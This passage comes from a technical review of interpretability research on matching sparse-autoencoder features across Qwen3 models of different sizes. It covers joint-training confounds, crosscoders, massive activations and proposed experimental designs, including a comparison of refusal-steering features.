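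SharedSAE's score of 0.785 is 1.8 times the 0.44 for separate SAEs and slightly higher than the 0.770 for two SAEs on the same model, Qwen3-1.7B. Four different models can't be more alike than one model is to itself, so the high score must come partly from joint training, which removes the arbitrary differences between separately trained dictionaries. Joint training may also have merged features that really differ, since the two features in the crosscoder example also had a correlation of 0.44 before they were merged.

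SPARC shows that the result can depend heavily on joint selection, but the drop in its median correlation from 0.94 to 0.00 exaggerates the effect. When features were selected separately for each model, Gemma-3 used only about 7,700 of SPARC's features, while OLMo-2 used about 31,100. Pairs that included Gemma-3 were scored mainly on frequently active features and had correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The other pairs included thousands of rarely active features, which pulled the overall median down to zero.

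### Testing whether the loss creates the agreement

The most direct test removes the part of the loss that rewards agreement. In a smaller training run, this lowered SharedSAE's median correlation from 0.874 to 0.698, and the variance that one model's features explained in another from 60% to 4%. But each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, remaining at about 94% of what a separate SAE achieved.

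So the loss creates some of the agreement, with almost no drop in quality for the individual models. Earlier evidence showed that one model can have many different dictionaries of similar quality, and the loss seems to favour those that align with the other models' dictionaries. The remaining correlation of 0.698 also arose under training pressure, since this run still used the same selected features for every model.

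When features in the final dictionary were selected from each model alone, all four models shared 59 of 128 features for a typical token, compared with about 3 by chance. Those 59 features alone explained 72.5% of the variance, so they weren't just minor features. Joint selection during measurement can't explain this overlap, but joint training still could, because it had already pushed the four encoders to respond to the same tokens.

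The SharedSAE permutation control has the same weakness. It shuffled the features 100 times among others that fired about equally often, and the real pairings always scored higher. This rules out chance and similar firing rates as explanations, but not agreement created by the loss, which would also beat random pairings.

Descriptions of features transferred well between models in a selected sample. The team chose 90 widely used, highly correlated features and labelled each one in all four models, using each model's strongest examples and without looking at the other models' labels. For 88 of the features, all four labels described the same concept. In a broader automatic test of 100 features, only about 17% of the shared descriptions were clear enough in at least one model to include in the transfer results. Although descriptions played no part in the loss, features trained to fire on the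 same text will naturally get similar labels.

Interventions are better evidence, because the dictionary's training loss doesn't use the models' outputs. The team added the same feature's direction to each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The lists for different models had a median overlap of 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. That overlap is modest, but it counts only identical strings, so it misses words with the same meaning in different languages. For example, one feature for geological layers raised the scores of English words in Gemma-3 and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3.

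When 12 features were used to steer the models' writing at a moderate strength, the intended concept appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often, while random features changed its frequency by at most 4 points. Features for month names failed to steer any model at any strength. These features may detect month names without helping the model write them, so their agreement across models is evidence only about how the models detect month names.

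### Adding a model after the dictionary is fixed

SharedSAE's strongest answer to the objection is to attach a new model after training has finished. It trains a dictionary on three models, freezes it, and then trains only an encoder and decoder for a fourth. Freezing the dictionary fixes each feature's description and when it fires in the original three models. The features can't change to suit the fourth model, so such changes can't explain any agreement with it.

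On average, the new models reached 97.9% of the variance explained by a separate SAE. Their features had a median correlation of 0.785 with the original models' features, the same as in joint training. Among other models, Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different attention design in three quarters of its blocks, reached 97.2%. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Hunyuan-1.8B slightly exceeded the explained variance of their own separate SAEs.

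The correlations still partly reflect training, because the new encoder learns to work with features learned from the original models. The good reconstruction doesn't prove much on its own, since an encoder and decoder trained on one model are an SAE for that model. Together, though, the results show that each new model has a nearly optimal dictionary whose features fire much like the original ones. Two separately trained SAEs can therefore look quite different even when well-aligned dictionaries exist for both models.

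A simpler version gives the new model a decoder but no encoder, so the decoder has to reconstruct the new model's activations from the old models' features alone. It explained 80% as much variance as a separate SAE for Gemma-3 and 88% as much for Qwen3.5-2B. This is cleaner evidence, because the new model doesn't affect which features are active. Some of the success may reflect the shared text, since every model's activations depend heavily on the current word. Repeating the test on a model with random weights would help show how much of it does.

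None of these experiments tests a large change in size. All the language models have between about 1 and 2 billion parameters, and *SharedSAE* says that larger scales remain untested. Qwen3.5-2B is close in size to Qwen3-1.7B and belongs to a later generation. *SharedSAE* also uses artificial data with 512 known concepts and three synthetic models of widths 128, 192 and 256. The shared dictionary helped the narrowest model most, so a difference in width isn't a problem in itself. But that doesn't show how the method would handle a large model with concepts that a small one lacks.

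### Crosscoders for a small and a larger model

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained crosscoders on models of different sizes within one family, including two Qwen3 models. The study was about what a small model learns when a larger one scores the small model's own answers token by token, but its results also give a rough count of features that belong mainly to the larger model.

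One crosscoder compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a version of Qwen3-4B-Base further trained with reinforcement learning. Of its 32,768 features, only 24 had decoder vectors over four times as long in the larger model as in the smaller one. In a second crosscoder, trained after the smaller model had been trained on the larger model's answers, the number was 25.

Yu and colleagues also compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with two 7-billion-parameter models based on Qwen. Each crosscoder included the small model twice, before and after distillation. To allow for differences in width, they summed the absolute entries of each direction and divided by the square root of its model's hidden size. They counted a feature as dominated by the larger model if that model accounted for more than half the total of these scaled sums. One of the larger models dominated 42 features and the other dominated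 30.

These features were also present in the small model. On average, each of its two positions had a 19% share, which leaves 62% for the larger model. The small model's direction was therefore about 30% as long as the larger model's. The examples include place names, titles of works and dates of web posts. A model with 1.5 billion parameters probably represents all of these in some form, so the larger models may have narrower or stronger versions of them instead of new concepts.

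The crosscoder's design would keep the counts low, so they are weaker evidence of extensive sharing than they seem. A feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the loss more than one that helps only the larger model, and including the small model twice increases this imbalance. In the comparisons with the 7-billion-parameter models, the crosscoders explained about 81–82% of the variance in the small model and 76–77% in the larger one. Features specific to the larger model could be in the variance left unexplained.

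The comparison that produced 30 features is the cleanest test of size, because both models had the same kind of reasoning training. The 42-feature comparison and the Qwen3 one also involve extra reinforcement learning. A further-trained copy of the small model, with the same width, dominated no features. The increase from 0 to 30 may reflect size, but it could also arise because the larger model was trained separately and isn't a copy.

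Features specific to one model can also be misleading. According to an Anthropic research note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they fire about ten times as often as shared features and often respond to unrelated things. One possible reason is that the dictionary learns a feature useful to only one model only if that feature fires often. The dictionary would then be especially likely to miss a rare concept found only in the larger model.

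Yu and colleagues' main result is that, in all three comparisons with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 98% of its frequently used features fired within 20% of their original rate after distillation. None of the larger model's features became shared. This makes it less likely that distillation alone explains similarities between Qwen3's instruction-tuned models, although the experiment covered only a short period of maths training.

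In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tried to reduce the pressure towards sharing by reserving some features for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The second pair differs in family as well as size, so it can't isolate the effect of size.

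## How to test the question on the Qwen3 models

No published study appears to have matched individual features between Qwen3 models of different sizes. Yu and colleagues' crosscoders only give a count of the features that belong mainly to the larger model, and Vitenko moved a single direction. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports that a shared SAE activates many of the same features in a Qwen3 model as in models from other families. For each pair of models, the sets of 32 strongest features have an overlap of about 0.60, where 1 means identical. The paper includes only one Qwen3 model, so it doesn't compare Qwen3 sizes.

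*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It studies five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a feedforward block's output from its input. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs information about the noun before writing it. The 14B model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a".

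Hanna and Ameisen found features for an upcoming word, such as "accountant", that were already active at "is". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features didn't make "an" more likely. This is good evidence that several sizes have features with the same causal role, but it doesn't show that the features match token by token. Hanna and Ameisen chose the features separately in each model, keeping those that raised the word's score or had the word in at least five of their ten strongest examples, so two features can both qualify and still fire on rather different text.

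The smallest models seldom had such features active at "is". They may still have an "accountant" feature, because the features Hanna and Ameisen found seem to represent the word in general and not just in planning. If so, the 1.7B and 14B features would represent the same concept but fire on different tokens, which would lower their activation correlation.

### The available dictionaries

Two large SAE collections cover Qwen3: *Qwen-Scope* and the suite in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. There are also smaller releases, such as juiceb0xc0de's *qwen3-0.6b-SAE*, which has an SAE for every layer of the smallest model.

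| Collection | Model | Hidden size | Layers | Features | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* | 1.7B base | 2,048 | all 28 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 8B base | 4,096 | all 36 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 30B-A3B base | 2,048 | all 48 | 32,768 | 50 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 30B-A3B base | 2,048 | all 48 | 131,072 | 100 |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | 1.7B instruct | 2,048 | all 28 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 80 or 160 |
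| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | 4B instruct | 2,560 | all 36 | 16,384 | 80 |
| *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features* | 8B instruct | 4,096 | first 9 of 36 | 65,536 | 160 |
| juiceb0xc0de | 0.6B instruct | 1,024 | all 28 | 32,768 | about 50 |

The Qwen Team trained its TopK SAEs on in-house pre-training text. The instruct suite uses JumpReLU SAEs trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages. It also covers attention and feedforward outputs for the 1.7B and 4B models, but the paper promised the weights only "in the coming months". In the 0.6B collection, an accidental restart spoiled the training at layer 17.

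The 0.6B and 1.7B models would be the natural pair for isolating the effect of width, but differences between their SAEs would confound the comparison. The 0.6B SAEs have the same number of features as the *Qwen-Scope* SAEs for 1.7B and about as many active per token, but they differ in SAE type, training text and whether the model is instruction-tuned. The openly available transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used cover the most sizes, but each describes a single feedforward block, and a deeper model may spread the same computation over more blocks. *Qwen-Scope* is the best choice for a first comparison of residual streams because it covers every layer of two dense models with one training recipe.

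### Comparing the 1.7B and 8B models

Researchers could run the same 10 million tokens through both base models, then use half of the text to choose layers and partners and the other half to score them. The text should include code and many languages, because a stitch trained mostly on English worked badly for Greek.

Each pair of layers has 32,768 × 65,536, or about 2.1 billion, possible feature pairs. There are 28 × 36 = 1,008 pairs of layers, which makes about 2.2 trillion correlations in all. Most activations are zero, which reduces the work. With 50 features active in each model, only 50 × 50 = 2,500 products per token can be nonzero, so ten million tokens take about 25 billion multiplications per pair of layers. The sum of those products for each feature pair, together with each feature's own sum and sum of squares, is enough to compute every correlation. Storing the 2.1 billion sums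 of products for one pair of layers takes about 8.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

Researchers could also skip most of the 1,008 layer pairs. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, trained a network to predict every layer of one model from all the layers of another, using seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned pairings roughly followed depth, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. When predicting larger models from smaller ones, the network scored 0.81 on one retrieval measure, compared with 0.69 when each layer could use only the layer at the same relative depth. The study used only the last token of each prompt, so the result may not hold at other positions. Still, it is a good reason to search a band of layers around equal relative depth. A band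 of four layers on either side would leave fewer than 250 pairs to test.

The average feature fires about 1,526 times per million tokens in the 1.7B dictionary (50/32,768) and about 763 times in the 8B dictionary (50/65,536). Many features fire far less often, so researchers also need to set a minimum number of firings. Lim and colleagues ignored features that fired fewer than 100 times. On five million tokens, that rule would keep features that fire at least once per 50,000 tokens on average.

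The difference in firing rates limits the correlations. Suppose an 8B feature fires only where its 1.7B partner does, but half as often, and both always fire with the same strength. Their correlation is then about

$$r \approx \sqrt{\frac{763}{1{,}526}} \approx 0.71$$

This barely passes a cutoff of 0.7, and any noise would push it below. The 8B dictionary with k = 100 avoids the problem, because its average feature also fires 1,526 times per million tokens. But dictionaries with more active features tend to be less stable across seeds, so it makes sense to run both versions and see how much the match rate changes.

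One-to-one matching can pair at most 32,768 of the 65,536 features in the 8B dictionary, so at least half will have no partner even if the two models have identical features. Researchers should search for matches from each model's features to the other's, and report the share of matched features separately for each model.

### The 1.7B and 30B-A3B models have the same width

The 30B-A3B model also has a hidden size of 2,048, so researchers can compute cosines between its decoder directions and those of the 1.7B model. But the two models started from different random weights, so their axes are unrelated. Even if they had exactly the same features in rotated coordinates, the best cosine for each feature would be about 0.10, the chance level for 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions. A researcher could easily mistake this result for proof that the models share no features.

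High raw cosines would also be suspicious. The 1.7B dictionary and the narrower 30B-A3B dictionary have the same shape, so if the Qwen Team trained both from the same seed, features that moved little during training would still match, as may have happened in McCann's experiment.

Equal width helps once researchers align the two models with a stitch, because the stitch is a square matrix and the small model's width doesn't limit which directions it can reach. Researchers could also restrict the stitch to a rotation and test whether it brings matched features together on held-out text. However, the 30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, so a poor match could come from its design rather than its size.

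### A few huge activations can distort the comparison

Transformers often produce huge values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these "massive activations" can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this direction using one feature or many combinations of partly aligned ones, and TopK gives it no reason to prefer any of them. SAEs with different seeds therefore use different features for it. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. (A feature's importance is the damage to the model's predictions when someone removes it.)

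If the same happens in Qwen3, comparing only the most important features of the 1.7B and 8B models would show almost no overlap, however much the models have in common. The effect on a comparison of the whole dictionaries should be small, because the features responsible made up only about 1% of each dictionary.

Massive activations also inflate explained variance. If the main direction has a share w₁ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

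$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}$$

With w₁ = 0.97, an SAE that leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained leaves a third of the other 3% unexplained. This may be why explained variance in the 0.6B collection jumps from 0.74 at layer 1 to 0.996 at layer 2. juiceb0xc0de warns against comparing the numbers across model families for a similar reason.

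The Qwen Team removed activations with extremely large norms before training, and found them most often at the first token in the 1.7B and 8B models. That should help, but it may not solve the problem. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token reduced the main direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share in Qwen-2.5-7B was still 99.7%. The Qwen Team filtered by norm rather than position, which may work better.

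Researchers can compute w₁ on the tokens they keep. If it is still large, they should remove the main direction from both models' activations before fitting a stitch, because the stitch could otherwise explain nearly all the variance by getting that one direction right. They should also leave out features partly aligned with that direction when choosing important features to study. For SAEs trained from scratch, Delisle and Tan recommend removing the direction first and adding it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that matched across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

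### Separating model size from dictionary width and random seeds

The 8B dictionary in *Qwen-Scope* is twice as wide as the 1.7B one, but the instruct suite has dictionaries of equal width for some pairs of models. Its 1.7B and 4B models both have dictionaries of 16,384 features, with 80 active per token, at every layer. Its 1.7B and 8B models both have dictionaries of 65,536 features, with 160 active per token, but only for the first quarter of the 8B model's layers. If the match rate is similar when the dictionaries are equally wide and when their widths are proportional to the models' widths, dictionary width probably isn't what determines it.

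If a 4B feature has no match in the 1.7B model's dictionary of 16,384 features, researchers can search that model's 65,536-feature dictionary before concluding that the feature is missing.

The released collections don't include a second seed for each dictionary, so they don't provide a same-model baseline. *Qwen-Scope*'s versions with 50 and 100 active features can't serve as one because they differ in sparsity. Other papers have such baselines. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) used three seeds for SAEs with 65,536 features at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, halfway through the model. In *SharedSAE*, the two Qwen3 dictionaries with different seeds had a correlation of 0.770 for best matches and 0.871 for features that were each other's best match. These baselines come from different recipes, so it would be better to train new SAEs for both models in the same way, at layer 14 of the 1.7B model and layer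 18 of the 8B.

This needn't take much compute at a few layers. juiceb0xc0de trained all 28 SAEs for the 0.6B model in about three hours on one graphics card. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns in its subtitle that good scores on standard tests after a short run don't guarantee reproducible features. For one type of Qwen3-8B SAE, training on a hundredth of the data gave a recovered-loss score of 0.984, compared with 0.989 for the full amount. The scores for automatic explanations were 0.852 and 0.866.

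Two seeds per model give one same-model comparison for each size and four comparisons for each pair of sizes. That is enough to estimate an overall match rate but not to support claims about missing features. In the earlier example of 17,000 stable features, about 40 would be missing from both dictionaries by chance. With three dictionaries, about two would be missing from all of them.

Researchers also need a measure of chance agreement. When Lim and colleagues rotated one of two dictionaries at random, no pair of features reached a cosine similarity of 0.7. They also found that a feature's second-best match in the other dictionary fired on quite different tokens, with a median correlation of at most 0.03. Both checks would also work after stitching the 1.7B and 8B models. A second-best match almost as good as the best would suggest that one feature has split into several.

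Even with all these controls, nobody can measure how much two Qwen3-1.7B models would differ if they started from different weights, because the Qwen Team released only one pre-training run of each size. If the average best correlation between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B were about 0.08 below the same-model baseline, that would not be good evidence that size matters, because retraining Pythia-160m lowered the correlation by about that much.

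### Distilled models and shared embeddings

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Qwen Team distilled six models from larger ones: the dense models from 0.6B to 14B and the 30B-A3B. The team first trained these six on answers from larger models. It then had them generate their own answers and trained them to bring their token probabilities closer to those of a teacher, either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. The instruction-tuned 1.7B, 4B and 8B models therefore had the same one or two teachers, which could make their features more alike.

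Distillation took place after pre-training, so the base models in *Qwen-Scope* avoid this bias. Researchers could estimate its size by applying the same *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries to the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 1.7B and 8B models. If the correlations between the two sizes were higher for the instruction-tuned versions, post-training probably made the models more alike. This assumes that the dictionaries still reconstruct the instruction-tuned models' activations well, which researchers should check first.

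The 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models each use one matrix for both input and output embeddings, while the larger dense models use separate matrices. The report doesn't specify this for the 30B-A3B, but a table in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) marks it the same way as the 8B and 32B, so it apparently has separate matrices too.

Shared embeddings matter most when researchers compare features through the vocabulary. The 1.7B model uses the same vector to represent "March" as an input and to score it as an output, so an early feature that detects "March" will tend to raise the score of "March", even if later layers use the feature for something else. In the 8B model, the input and output vectors can be unrelated. Its "March" feature could fire on exactly the same tokens as the one in the 1.7B model, and the two could still have a low vocabulary cosine.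 Comparing activations avoids this problem, but the models may also organise their first and last layers differently because only one of them shares embeddings.

The bias should make the 1.7B and 8B models look less alike than their difference in size alone would, but it shouldn't affect the comparison between the 1.7B and 4B. The transcoders cover all three models, so they could be used to test this. The 4B is about 2.4 times as large as the 1.7B, and the 8B is twice as large as the 4B. If the 4B and 8B matched much worse than the 1.7B and 4B, mainly in the first and last layers, the embeddings would be the likely cause.

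### Testing whether matched features do the same thing

A first test that takes little effort is to compare the refusal features in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features*. The paper found one feature in the 1.7B model and one in the 4B that make the model refuse requests when added to the residual stream. They are at similar depths, layer 18 of 28 and layer 19 of 36, counting from zero. On unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set of questions for testing refusals, adding the feature raised the refusal rate from 60% to 76% in the 1.7B model and from 69% to 95% in the 4B.

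The 4B model also refused 52% of safe requests, up from 3%, so its feature seems to cause refusal in general and not just recognition of harm. Steering with a random feature almost eliminated refusals on unsafe prompts. This control is hard to interpret because the score only checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense output would also count as not refusing.

The paper didn't report whether the 1.7B and 4B refusal features match. Once the weights are available, researchers could run both models on the same text and see where the 4B feature ranks among all 16,384 candidate matches for the 1.7B feature. They could then map the 1.7B feature's direction into the 4B model and test whether it has the same effect as the 4B model's own feature. Both models learned from the same teachers, though, so their refusal features may be unusually likely to match.

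A broader test should use a few hundred matched pairs with a range of correlations and firing rates. For each feature with decoder direction d, researchers can add αd to the residual stream h in a set of contexts C and record the average change in the log probability of every possible next token:

$$e = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big[\log p(\cdot\mid c,\,h+\alpha d)-\log p(\cdot\mid c,\,h)\big]$$

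Qwen3 models share a tokenizer with 151,669 tokens, so this list covers the same tokens in both models, and the two lists can be correlated directly. Unlike the vocabulary cosine, this comparison includes effects that pass through later layers. The strength α should be close to the feature's usual activation, since very strong steering in any direction disrupts a model. Subtracting the average list over many features removes changes that almost any steering would cause. The control is a non-matching feature from the other model with a similar firing rate.

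The experiment should also apply the small model's direction to the larger model after mapping it through a linear stitch, and do the same with the direction of a random small-model feature, using the same stitch. This tests the linear map separately from the dictionaries.

### Which results would favour each view

| View | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models share a feature space | Match rates between sizes are close to the same-model baselines, and matched features have similar arrangements and effects | Many stable features in each model have no counterpart in the other, even as a sum of narrower features |
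| Features carry over through a linear map | Mapped directions work about as well as the larger model's own, on new text and in many languages | Mapped directions do no better than mapped random features |
| Dictionaries are too unstable to compare | Two dictionaries for one model match so poorly that a difference between sizes would be hard to detect | Most features recur across seeds, and the same ones match or fail to match between sizes each time |
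| Larger models add new features | Stable 8B features have no counterpart in several wide 1.7B dictionaries, and the 1.7B model predicts unusually badly where they fire | The missing features appear once the 1.7B dictionary is wider |

Several of these views could hold at once. For example, if two 1.7B dictionaries shared 45% of their features and a 1.7B dictionary shared 42% with an 8B one, the first and third views would both gain support. Dictionaries from the two models would look nearly as similar as two dictionaries for one model, but most features would still be too unreliable to label once and reuse. If mapped directions also steered the 8B model well, researchers could transfer tools without relying on the 8B dictionary.

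A 20% match rate between sizes would be much harder to explain by instability if the same-model baselines were 70% or more. Researchers would then need to use the wider 1.7B dictionary and sums of narrow features to tell whether the 8B model had new concepts or finer versions of old ones.
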